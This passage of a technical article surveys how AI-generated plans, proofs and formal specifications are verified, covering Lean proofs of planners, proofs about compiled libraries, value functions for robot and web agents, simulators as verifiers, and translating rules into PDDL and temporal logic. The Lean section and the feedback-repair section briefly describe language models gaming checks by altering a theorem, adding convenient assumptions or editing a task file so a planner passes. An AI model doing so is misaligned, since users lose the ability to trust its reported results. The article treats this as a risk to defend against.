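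An ordinary program first converted the PDDL description into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol then turned a strategy in pseudocode into a Lean program, which had to solve six small tasks before the model attempted a proof. In seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once and corrected it using Lean's error messages. In the other six, it replied that the proof was too complex, so Stein and colleagues had it outline the proof and then prove the parts separately. This worked in five of those domains, so Lean accepted proofs for 12 of the 13 in total. Each took 9 to 54 minutes, including the time to write the program.

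Transport was the exception. Its program solved every task in the easy and medium test sets, so it may well be complete, but the test results can't prove this.

A language model might also get a proof accepted without proving the intended theorem, for example by changing the theorem or adding a convenient assumption. Stein and colleagues therefore confirmed that the theorem was unchanged and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also rejected code that changes how Lean reads later code and rechecked the finished proof from scratch.

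With an accepted proof, users only need to check that a new task meets the constraints, and validating each plan becomes optional. But the theorem does not cover the length of the plans. The converter handles only part of PDDL and is itself a Python program that users have to trust.

### Proofs about compiled code

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used language models to write proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

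The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different 100-byte inputs. Anthropic and Theorem converted each test into a theorem that the program exits normally on every input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq, another proof checker.

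The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

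EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the main limits:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the places where fuzz tests call the libraries. Code that those tests never reach is outside the theorems.
- Inputs must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The theorems rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions.
- The programs run on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

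The third limit matters most to anyone who wants correct results. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file could still be proved never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks implicit rules about how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic and Theorem did prove a stronger result in one case, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

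The fourth limit means the theorems don't automatically apply to the x86 processors in most servers, because a compiler produces different code for them. Proofs for x86 are at an earlier stage. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof of a complete run of a single x86 program on Linux.

### The objection that a proof covers only its own model

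Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because it doesn't matter if they hallucinate. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, object that the checker establishes only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. It can't determine whether the formal model matches the code or whether the theorem states what people want. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a person can easily check a bug report, but a proof makes a claim about all inputs, and a mistake in any of the proof's definitions may invalidate that claim.

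The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on who or what wrote the definitions. It is most serious when a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the specification. Stein and colleagues reduced the risk by writing the constraints themselves and using a fixed converter. Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled code, so they didn't need a formal model of each programming language or a correct compiler. Keles points out that they still had to rely on their models of the processor and of Linux.

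One way to connect a formal model to the code is to translate the code mechanically. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) does this for cryptographic programs in Rust. A mechanical translator can have bugs, but fixing one of its rules fixes the translation of every program that uses the rule, whereas a language model might make a different mistake each time.

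Another way is to prove that the code and the model are equivalent. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers proved properties of a model of a blockchain's balance checks before anyone had written the code, and later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model. If such a proof would take too much work, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This takes little work but can miss differences.

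A proof usually doesn't cover every part of a running system. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* lists what users of HACL*, a verified cryptography library, still have to trust: the verification framework, two compilers, and any unverified code that the library depends on. Users found bugs in the unverified parts, such as code that handles byte order on different machines. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

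Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and the components they trust. For one of the 123 libraries, the statement might be, "These entry points exit without crashing on any input under 64 MB, provided that Rocq and the models of RISC-V and Linux are correct."

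## Judging actions with reinforcement learning systems

A plan validator, a model checker and a proof all need someone to write down what each action does. That is often impractical for a robot arm that has to push a carton without tipping it over, or for an agent that clicks through websites. A reinforcement learning system can still help, because it has learned from many attempts which actions tend to lead to success. Three of its parts can judge a candidate:

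| Part | How it judges an action | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Estimates the future reward after the action | A prediction for one particular policy |
| Trained policy | Continues from the resulting state many times | The share of runs in which this policy succeeds |
| Simulator | Executes the action or the whole plan | What would happen if the world behaved like the simulator |

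### What each verdict means

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for solving its task and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The exact Q-value of an action is then the probability of solving the task after taking it, as *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) notes. This probability depends on the policy that chooses the later actions. If a truck policy has learned to take every package to D, it never delivers p2 to A, so every action in the truck task has a value of 0 under this policy, including the correct ones. A value of 0 is equivalent to a planner's "no plan exists" only if it is the exact value under the best possible policy, and a neural network's estimates are almost never exact.

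Running the policy gives more direct evidence than a prediction does, but it requires a simulator or real attempts. If the policy succeeds in 17 of 20 runs, the estimated success rate is 85 per cent, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A low success rate may mean that the action was bad or that this policy can't make use of a good one.

A simulator gives a definite result for each run. If it is exact and each action always has the same effect in a given state, running a plan in it is equivalent to checking the plan with a plan validator. A program that implements the rules of chess correctly never accepts an illegal move, and an agent can test a database change on a copy of the database. Such simulators are close to sound verifiers, but one run covers only one starting state and one set of chance events or opponent's moves, and someone still has to define success. Physics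 simulators and learned models are further from being sound verifiers because they only approximate the world.

### A value function for the truck

Suppose the action that completes the delivery of both packages has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the truck needs n more actions to finish, the discounted reward is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose also that the truck is empty at A, and a language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to loading p1 and 0.4 to driving to B.

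| Next action | Actions needed | Value | Model's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to B | 7 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Load p1 | 8 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 | 0.6 | 0.29 |

Ranking the actions by value selects driving, but multiplying value by probability selects loading, which breaks the rule that p2 must arrive first. The language model assigns loading 1.5 times the probability of driving, while the value of driving is only 1.11 times that of loading. Driving would be selected only if the value of loading fell below 0.354. An action with a low value can therefore still be selected if its probability is high enough.

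Adding the rule to the reward helps only partly. If breaking the rule ended the task with no reward, the exact value of loading and the product would both be 0. But if the learned estimate were 0.4, the truck would still load p1.

A threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Accepting only actions with a value of at least 0.5 would give the right verdicts at A. But at the depot, the only good first action has a value of 0.478, because eight actions remain, so the threshold would reject it. The value also combines time and risk, so an action that finishes the task at once but works only 47.8 per cent of the time has the same value as a certain success eight actions away.

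### Multiplying probability by value

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that chooses actions for a kitchen robot. At each step, a language model gives the probability that each of the robot's skills, such as "pick up the sponge", is the right next step for the user's instruction. A value function estimates the probability that the robot can complete each skill from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. The process repeats until "done" has the highest product.

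Unlike the values in the truck table, SayCan's values predict only whether a skill will work, not whether it brings the whole task closer to completion. Loading p1 and driving to B would both score close to 1, so the choice between them would depend on the probabilities the language model assigns to them.

The robot received 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84 per cent of its plans correct, compared with 67 per cent when the language model chose skills without the value functions. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, at 64 per cent compared with 18. The robot carried out 74 per cent of all the instructions. Ahn and colleagues attribute 35 per cent of the errors to the value functions and the rest to the language model, which often stopped too early on long tasks, for example after bringing one of two objects.

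Multiplying scores can't catch that last mistake, because every skill in the incomplete plan is both likely and feasible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar plan that moves only one of two dishes to the sink when the user asked for all of them. The paper uses a separate check to catch this, in which a language model turns the instruction into a goal condition and the planner tests this condition against the states it predicts.

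### Choosing among several candidates

The language model can also propose several actions and leave the choice to the value function. There is a simple reason why this should help. Let Q be the exact value function of the policy that makes the proposals. A single proposal is worth E[Q(a)] on average, and the best of K proposals is worth

E[max(Q(a₁), …, Q(a_K))] ≥ E[Q(a)].

An agent that chooses this way at every step does at least as well as the original policy, provided the values are exact. This isn't guaranteed when the values are estimated, so any benefit has to be confirmed by testing.

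*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) tested the idea with agents that work on live websites. At each step, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) proposed three actions from a screenshot. A network with about 11 million parameters, trained on thousands of the agents' earlier successful and failed attempts, then scored each action. The table shows the percentage of 590 tasks that each agent completed.

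| Model | One proposal | Random choice of three | Highest value of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 40.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1 | 58.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4 | 72.1 | 88.8 |

For the two stronger models, choosing at random was much worse than asking for a single action, so the gain came from the scores, not from having alternatives. All three models are now old, and the gain was smallest for the strongest of them, so a current model might benefit less.

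A second language model can choose the action instead, as in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. When Biré and colleagues had GPT-4.1 choose among the smallest model's proposals, the agent completed 54.3 per cent of tasks, about as many as with the value function. But this required another call to a large model at every step.

They also examined a flight-search task that the smallest model always failed, using a successful run by GPT-4.1 to identify the correct action at each step. In about half of the steps, the three candidates did not include the correct action. In 36.2 per cent they did, but the value function ranked another action higher, and in 13.6 per cent the value function selected the correct one. Biré and colleagues conclude that the proposed actions were the main bottleneck. The value function's scores also seem poor, since it selected the correct action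 only 27 per cent of the time when it was available, about as often as a random choice among the three would. This was a single difficult task, though, and some of the other actions may have been acceptable too.

Scoring every detail of an action may be unnecessary. In *Planning without Search* (2025), a value function judges only the "thought" that comes before a language agent's action, such as an intention to appeal to an organisation's credibility, so the exact wording of the next message doesn't affect the score. The value function's training data can come from agents that plan badly, provided they try a variety of strategies.

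A robot arm can't wait several seconds between movements, so any check on its actions must be fast. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into short sequences of movements. They ran it 100 times on each of four simulated tasks and labelled every step with whether the attempt succeeded. They then trained a network with 845,000 parameters to predict success from the current images, the proposed movements and recent history. In use, the policy proposes two sequences, the network scores them, and the robot executes the first eight movements of the higher-scoring one before the process repeats.

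Average success on three tasks with a real arm rose from 44.7 to 67.3 per cent, with 50 attempts per task and a verifier trained on the real robot's own attempts. The improvement on one of the tasks, taking a cube out of a drawer and closing it, was small enough to be due to chance. The overall improvement in simulation, from 78.8 to 82.3 per cent, was also small enough to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.3 points if the 600 simulated attempts with each method were independent.

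The verifier added 37 milliseconds to a typical decision that otherwise took 681 milliseconds. When GPT-6 Astra chose between the same kind of candidates, the total rose to 7.4 seconds and the success rate was no higher. However, Hsieh and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each task, whereas a language model needs no such training.

### Searching ahead

Looking a few steps ahead reduces the need for a good value function. The agent tries H actions in a model of its environment and estimates the value only of the state it ends up in. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) scores such a trial as

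score = R + γᴴ V(s_H),

where R is the discounted reward collected during the H steps. Suppose the truck at A tries driving to B and loading p2. It then needs five more actions, so V = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, and the score is 0.9² × 0.656 ≈ 0.531, as before. If the estimate of V is wrong by 0.1, the score is wrong by only 0.081. A search seven steps deep reaches the goal and needs no estimate at all.

Trying every sequence soon becomes impossible, so programs often use *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly follows a path of promising actions, evaluates a new state at the end, and uses the result to update the average value of each action on the path. One common rule selects the action with the highest

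Q(s, a) + c P(a | s) √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a)).

Here P is the probability from the language model, N(s) counts visits to the state, n(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. In the truck example, the search tries loading first because the model gives it a higher probability. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on the values, so the search comes to favour driving. In SayCan's product, the language model's probability keeps the same weight throughout.

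Board games suit this method because their rules are exact. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports that tree search raised the strength of language models trained on such games by about 300 Elo points. A player rated 300 points higher can expect about 85 per cent of the points in a match. The language model both valued the moves and predicted their results, so the search had no independent rule engine to correct the model if it misunderstood the rules.

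A value estimate in chess can also miss immediate threats. One of the critics in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) adds up the pieces on each side, so a player who is a queen ahead scores 0.9 even if they are about to be checkmated. The experiments therefore added a language model to judge the position when the search stopped after ten moves, but no critic was needed when the search ran to the end of the game.

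Searching during operation is often too slow for a robot, so Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, searched in advance. They had found that existing robot policies solved simulated tasks in 33 per cent of single attempts, while at least one of 32 attempts succeeded 92 per cent of the time. The policies could therefore usually produce good actions, but these had to be identified. The researchers used tree search to explore the policies' proposals in simulation, and ran the policy onward from each new state to see the outcome. They then trained a Q-model, built on a small language model, to predict these outcomes, so the robot needed no simulator during operation.

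On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 250 attempts per method, success rose from 42.8 to 55.6 per cent. A simulated navigation test with a language model as the policy shows where the improvement came from:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposal | 39.2% |
| Majority vote among several proposals | 43.3% |
| Q-model trained without tree search | 50.8% |
| Q-model trained with tree search | 56.1% |

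*V-VLAPS* (2026) keeps the search in the robot's decision process instead, and uses learned values to direct it towards promising actions.

### Trying candidates in a simulator

A simulator gives a language model the predicted results of its plan before a robot carries it out. *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) builds a physics simulation from a single photo with depth information. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes ten plans, receives the simulated results, and can then revise its plans up to three times. In one task, the simulation showed a carton toppling when the robot pushed it near the top, and the model changed the plan to push at a more stable point.

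The robot attempted seven tasks ten times each, including shaping a rope and stacking bowls. It succeeded in 50 of the 70 attempts. When the language model had to judge its proposals without simulated results, the robot succeeded in only 10.

The system's verdict depends on the language model as well as the simulator. The model estimates physical properties such as mass and friction, and it checks from the final simulated state whether the plan achieved the goal. Liu and colleagues report that some plans worked in simulation but failed on the robot because the two behaved differently. Such differences can lead the system to accept a bad plan.

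A simulator can also reject a good action. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one simulation step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and the can flies out. The physics engine had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres, and it pushed them apart.

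On five tasks that involve placing objects in containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included a false contact of this kind. Such contacts did not always cause failure, because a can that flies out sometimes lands back in the basket, and 19 successful attempts included one too. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the setting responsible, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. An approximate simulator is therefore neither sound nor complete as a verifier of what will happen in the real world.

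Some systems replace the physics engine with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) predicts future camera images for each candidate action and uses a ready-made value model to rate how far the task has progressed. The value model receives images from only one camera, so it can misjudge an action if something blocks the view.

In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) tested a world model with a small robot arm that moves coloured blocks. GPT-4o proposed three plans, the world model predicted their results, and a critic scored whether the predicted steps were coherent and reached the goal. The robot succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, compared with 32 when it executed GPT-4o's first plan.

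Better plans explain little of this difference. GPT-4o's first plan was correct in 56 of the 60 attempts, so avoiding its wrong plans could account for at most four of the 18 additional successes. The others came from fewer slips while grasping and placing blocks, even though both systems used the same movement skills. The verifier may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or the robot may have slipped less often by chance.

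A separate test on 42 real scenes measured the world model more directly. The model ranked a correct plan first in 97.6 per cent of the scenes, compared with about 6 per cent expected from random choice. Eze and Crick used simulation to determine which plans were correct, so this figure measures agreement with a simulator.

With a weaker world model, the critic's verdict was almost useless. The robot succeeded with 59 per cent of the plans the critic had accepted and 67 per cent of those it hadn't. It executed these unaccepted plans because the system uses its best remaining plan if it runs out of attempts to find an acceptable one. This may be reasonable for moving blocks, but it means the critic can only delay a bad plan.

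### Why the highest score can be wrong

A value function learns from one policy's attempts, so its estimates can be poor outside the states that policy tends to reach. Kwok and colleagues use a general language model as the judge partly because trained reward models often fail to generalise to new domains. SayCan's value functions could have had a similar problem, because they came from policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, while the robot executed skills it had learned by imitation.

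A Q-model trained on one language model's proposals sometimes works with other language models. Xie and colleagues trained a Q-model on proposals from a Qwen3.5 model and then used it with five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemma. Average success rose for all five, but results on some types of task got worse. For example, GPT-4o's success on complex navigation instructions fell from 51.4 to 45.8 per cent.

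The score of the highest-scoring action also tends to be too high. Suppose eight actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 0.64 on average. Choosing that action does no harm, because all eight are equally good, but it would be a mistake to read 0.64 as its chance of success.

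Choosing the action with the highest estimated value does harm when some estimates are less reliable than others, because it favours the actions with the least reliable estimates. Suppose seven familiar actions each have a true value of 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. An eighth, unfamiliar action has a true value of only 0.3 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The unfamiliar action gets the highest score about 19 per cent of the time. If its error were as small as the others', this would almost never happen.

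Generating more candidates or searching further makes it more likely that an action is selected because of such an error. The highest score keeps rising, but the true quality of the selected action may level off or fall. This is called *over-optimisation* of the learned score.

The evidence is mixed on whether considering more candidates improves success. When Biré and colleagues raised the number of candidates from three to eight, their smallest agent completed 54.5 per cent of tasks instead of 55.7, a difference well within the margin of error, but its successful attempts took an average of 13.4 steps instead of 9.7. Many of the extra candidates were filler actions such as refreshing the page, and the value function had little training on such large sets. In tests by Xie and colleagues, by contrast, success kept rising up to 32 candidates, the most they tried.

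### Reducing the errors

One remedy is to lower the scores of uncertain actions. The Q-model of Xie and colleagues has five output layers that estimate the value separately. The robot takes the action with the highest

μ(s, a) − λ₁ σ(s, a) + λ₂ log p(a | s),

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and p is the probability of the action under the original policy. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly the system avoids disagreement and unusual actions.

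In the example with eight actions, subtracting one standard deviation from each score would reduce the chance of selecting the unfamiliar action from 19 to about 4 per cent. This assumes that the standard deviation reflects the true uncertainty, but the five estimates come from the same network and training data, so they can agree and all be wrong.

The last term keeps the choice close to what the policy would normally do, at the risk of repeating its mistakes. In the truck example with λ₁ = 0, the formula selects driving only if λ₂ is below about 0.13. With a suitable weight, an action with a good value can still be chosen despite its low probability. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, the instruction mentioned an apple on the sofa, but the requested object was a plate. The language model assigned a probability of 0.44 to a plan that went to the sofa and 0.06 to the correct plan. The Q-model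 assigned them values of −0.13 and 0.29, respectively, and the agent chose the correct plan.

Overestimation can also arise during training. Standard Q-learning adjusts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The maximum favours overestimates, and training passes them back to earlier states. Bista covers a remedy called Double DQN, in which one network selects the next action and another estimates its value. An error then raises the target only if both networks make it.

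Biré and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, which never asks for the value of an action that is missing from the training data. It fits the value V of a state by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V tends towards the average of the action values in the data. With τ = 0.8, setting V too low costs four times as much as setting it too high, so V moves towards the best of them. On data with many failures, this setting made the values overconfident and the agent worse, so Biré and colleagues reduced τ to 0.7.

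Training a value function on observed outcomes avoids the error that comes from learning from its own estimates. Hsieh and colleagues labelled each step as a success or failure according to how its attempt ended, and Xie and colleagues used the results of their simulated trials. The labels are crude, since a good first step in a failed attempt counts as a failure.

Training on an agent's own attempts can correct errors in the value function that guides it. Biré and colleagues trained an initial value function, let the agent act on its scores, and added the resulting attempts to the training data. If the value function rates a useless click too highly, the agent tries it and the next round of training includes the failure. Their smallest agent improved over about 27 rounds of data collection before levelling off. This method works on websites where a wrong click is harmless, but it is a poor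 way to learn about irreversible actions.

Some actions are safer to take after getting a second prediction of the result. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) compares a physics simulation with the predictions of a learned video model. In one case, the robot lifts a salt shaker in the simulation, but the shaker stays on the table in the video prediction. Nobody can tell which is right without trying the grasp, but the disagreement is a reason to check the grasp first.

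Even with these remedies, a low score does not forbid an action. If a rule must never be broken, the system should remove forbidden actions before it ranks the rest. A *shield* does this while an agent is running. In the truck example, checking the rule about p2 would remove "load p1", and the truck would drive to B no matter how strongly the language model preferred loading.

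## Writing the specification the verifier checks against

A shield can remove "load p1" only if someone has stated the rule about p2 correctly. Validators, model checkers and proof checkers depend on their specifications in the same way. People usually say what they want in ordinary language, so a person or a language model has to translate it into PDDL, temporal logic or another formal language. A careful translation takes seven steps:

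1. Fix the vocabulary. List the kinds of object, the actions and the facts that can be true or false, and describe each in a sentence.
2. Translate each requirement separately, and keep the original sentence next to its formula.
3. Check the syntax. A parser finds undeclared objects and facts with the wrong number of arguments.
4. Test the result on behaviours that it should accept and behaviours that it should reject.
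5. Compare it with an independent translation. A solver can search for a behaviour that one version accepts and the other rejects.
6. Have someone who knows the task read it clause by clause.
7. Keep versions. Rerun the tests after every change, and record which version produced each verdict.

Some requirements, such as "drive considerately", can't be expressed in the specification's vocabulary. They belong on a list of what the verifier doesn't check, so that nobody assumes a pass covers them.

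### A truck rule translated wrongly

The dispatcher's rule is that the truck must not pick up p1 until p2 has arrived at A, or ¬in(p1) U at(p2, A). Suppose a language model writes this instead:

□(in(p1) → ◇at(p2, A)).

The formula means that whenever p1 is in the truck, p2 must be at A at that moment or later. It has valid syntax and accepts the correct eight-step plan. But it also accepts the nine-step plan that delivers p1 first, because p2 eventually reaches A.

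The faulty formula accepts every plan that reaches the goal, since the goal already requires p2 to end up at A. Testing the formula on the nine-step plan, which it should reject, exposes the mistake. Searching with a model checker for a plan that reaches the goal but breaks the rule also exposes it. The checker returns the nine-step plan for the correct formula but finds nothing for the faulty one, which shows that the faulty rule has no effect. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar check for rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. A program looks for syntax errors and rules that have no effect, and a language model judges whether the rules' meaning fits the original instructions.

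A subtler mistake gets past both tests:

¬at(p1, D) U at(p2, A).

This formula forbids delivering p1 too early, while the dispatcher's rule forbids picking it up too early. It accepts the eight-step plan and rejects the nine-step one. A model checker can find the shortest plan that reaches the goal and on which this formula and the correct one disagree. This plan has ten steps. The truck picks up p1 at A, puts it straight down again, and then follows the correct plan. The dispatcher can now say whether the early pickup matters. If it does, we add the ten-step plan to the tests; otherwise, the English sentence was stricter than the dispatcher intended.

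*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) leaves less room for faulty formulas. Its system translates a sentence into an intermediate form, and a fixed mapping turns that form into temporal logic without changing its structure. The mapping can't turn "until" into "eventually", but if the translator renders "pick up" as "deliver", the formula will contain the same mistake.

### How well language models translate planning tasks

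In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave language models an English description of a task and the PDDL actions, and asked them to write a file specifying the objects, starting state and goal. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A parser could read 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's files and a planner could find a plan for 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task, so most of the plans would have been for the wrong one. The best model the researchers trained for this described the right task in 34.2 per cent of its files.

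Two files can look different and describe the same task, so Zuo and colleagues test whether they are equivalent. They first add to each goal every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states. They then turn both files into graphs, with a node for each object and each fact, and look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. In the truck example, "p1 at D and p2 at A" is equivalent to the same goal with "truck empty" added, because both packages must have left the truck when the goal is met. Adding "truck at D" would change the task, since the nine-step plan ends with the truck at A.

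A significant share of the errors came from models ignoring the PDDL they were given. For instance, they declared object types in domains that have none, probably because many published versions of those domains include types.

These scores are now out of date. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 300 of the Planetarium problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79.7 per cent right at the first attempt, Gemma 4 31B got 61.2 per cent, and Qwen3-Coder 30B got only 15.2 per cent. Sonnet's score understates its performance, because the English description contradicted the reference answer in 58 of the floor-tile problems. That left 242 problems that a model could get right, and Sonnet got 239 of them. The same defects affect about a fifth of the full test set, too few to explain most of GPT-4o's errors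 in 2024.

Translating only the goal is a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of a company that uses planners to test video games. Six models received the PDDL actions and a list of objects, and had to write each goal in PDDL or reply that it couldn't be expressed. They were right 92 to 96 per cent of the time.

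Several things explain the distance between these scores and GPT-4o's 24.8 per cent:

- A Planetarium answer is much longer. More than half of the block-stacking problems contain 41 to 60 facts. If each fact independently had a 99 per cent chance of being right, a file with 50 facts would be entirely correct about 60 per cent of the time, and a goal with three facts 97 per cent of the time.
- Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express. "Cannot be expressed" counted as correct for these, whatever reason the model gave, so a model that always replied this way would have scored 50 per cent.
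- A PDDL expert reviewed any goal that didn't match a reference answer exactly, and could accept an unusual but correct one.
- All six models are newer than GPT-4o.

The last of these probably matters a lot, because Sonnet 4.6 did the longer job almost perfectly. But Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and its three domains are simple, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a request that a dispatcher types in a hurry.

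The errors that Balyo and colleagues call false positives deserve the most attention. Each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that had no correct translation, and a planner given such a goal would pursue something the user never asked for. Adding a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, such as a missing predicate, to the prompt reduced these errors. Accuracy on large tasks improved when the prompt gave only the objects and left out the starting state.

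### Drafting the actions

Both of these tests supplied the actions. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that benchmarks provide different amounts of information. In Text2World, the model must write the actions but is given descriptions of the predicates, while PDDLCoder's own benchmark withholds the predicates, preconditions and effects. Scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

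In 2023, *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* used GPT-4 to draft 41 actions, most of them for a household robot. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and kept a list of predicates, each with an English description, so that later actions could reuse them. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because a predicate invented for one action can reveal a missing precondition in another. For example, "open a cupboard" introduces the idea that a cupboard can be closed, so the action of taking something out of a cupboard needs a precondition that the cupboard is open.

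People who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the drafts. Only three were syntax errors, which a validator can catch. The other 56 were factual. For example, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object with other things stacked on top of it. The reviewers described each mistake in English, and GPT-4 revised the PDDL. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 messages because one correction had to be repeated and two others introduced new errors.

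With the corrected actions, the planner Fast Downward solved 95 per cent of the household tasks, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4 planning alone. All the planner's failures came from wrongly translated goals. A language model can therefore apply corrections, but experts found the 56 errors, so the experiment didn't test whether ordinary users would notice them.

Stronger models still have this problem. In *ALPSBench*, nine language models wrote actions for 24 new domains. Their PDDL usually had valid syntax and led to executable plans, but the plans rarely passed validation. Similarity to a reference is also a poor guide to whether PDDL works. In *Agent2World* (2025), PDDL that a model wrote in one attempt had the highest score of any method for similarity to the reference text, at 82.8, but only 45.5 per cent of it could be executed.

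### What feedback can repair

The system can then run a planner on the draft and return any errors to the language model. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines* found that models write substantially better PDDL when this feedback is structured and informative. In a typical failure from *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, the draft for a delivery task leaves out a road between two places. The file parses, but the planner finds no plan, so the system asks the model for a small edit that adds the missing road.

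Such repairs added little in that study. Of the files that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with valid syntax, the planner could solve 9.7 per cent before the model was trained on the task and 80.1 per cent after it was trained on matched pairs of descriptions and PDDL. Adding up to five rounds of feedback raised this to 80.7 per cent.

The loop also stops as soon as the planner succeeds, whether or not the file describes the right task. Suppose the road between A and B really is closed. A correct description of the truck task then has no plan, and a language model told to fix the failure might add the road to the file. The study couldn't reveal this fault because all its test tasks were solvable.

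Language models can be unreliable at checking the meaning. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a file only if it parsed, a planner solved it, VAL accepted the plan and GPT-4.1-mini found no mismatch with the English text. On 60 Planetarium tasks, with one worked example in the prompt, 35 files passed, but 12 of those didn't match the reference. Some mismatches may come from the faulty floor-tile descriptions. But Rosa and colleagues also compared 24 of the model's judgments with their own and agreed with only 13. The model accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model, but runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar gap between passing the checks and matching the reference.

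Self-review can also damage correct translations. Across five benchmarks in planning, logic and constraint problems, Vaccarino and colleagues found that it broke 11.8 per cent of the specifications that had been correct, more than it repaired. On Planetarium, it lowered Sonnet 4.6's score from 79.7 to 70.3 per cent.

Their alternative lets an ordinary program find the faults. For example, the program compares the number of objects in the text with the number in the file, and tests whether any action could make a goal fact true. The language model then proposes a repair, and the program keeps it only if the detected faults decrease and several other conditions hold. This method broke only 1.3 per cent of correct specifications. The program can't detect a requirement that the model left out, because the specification still runs without errors. Only a test, another translation or a careful reader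 will find the omission.

### Turning written rules into logic

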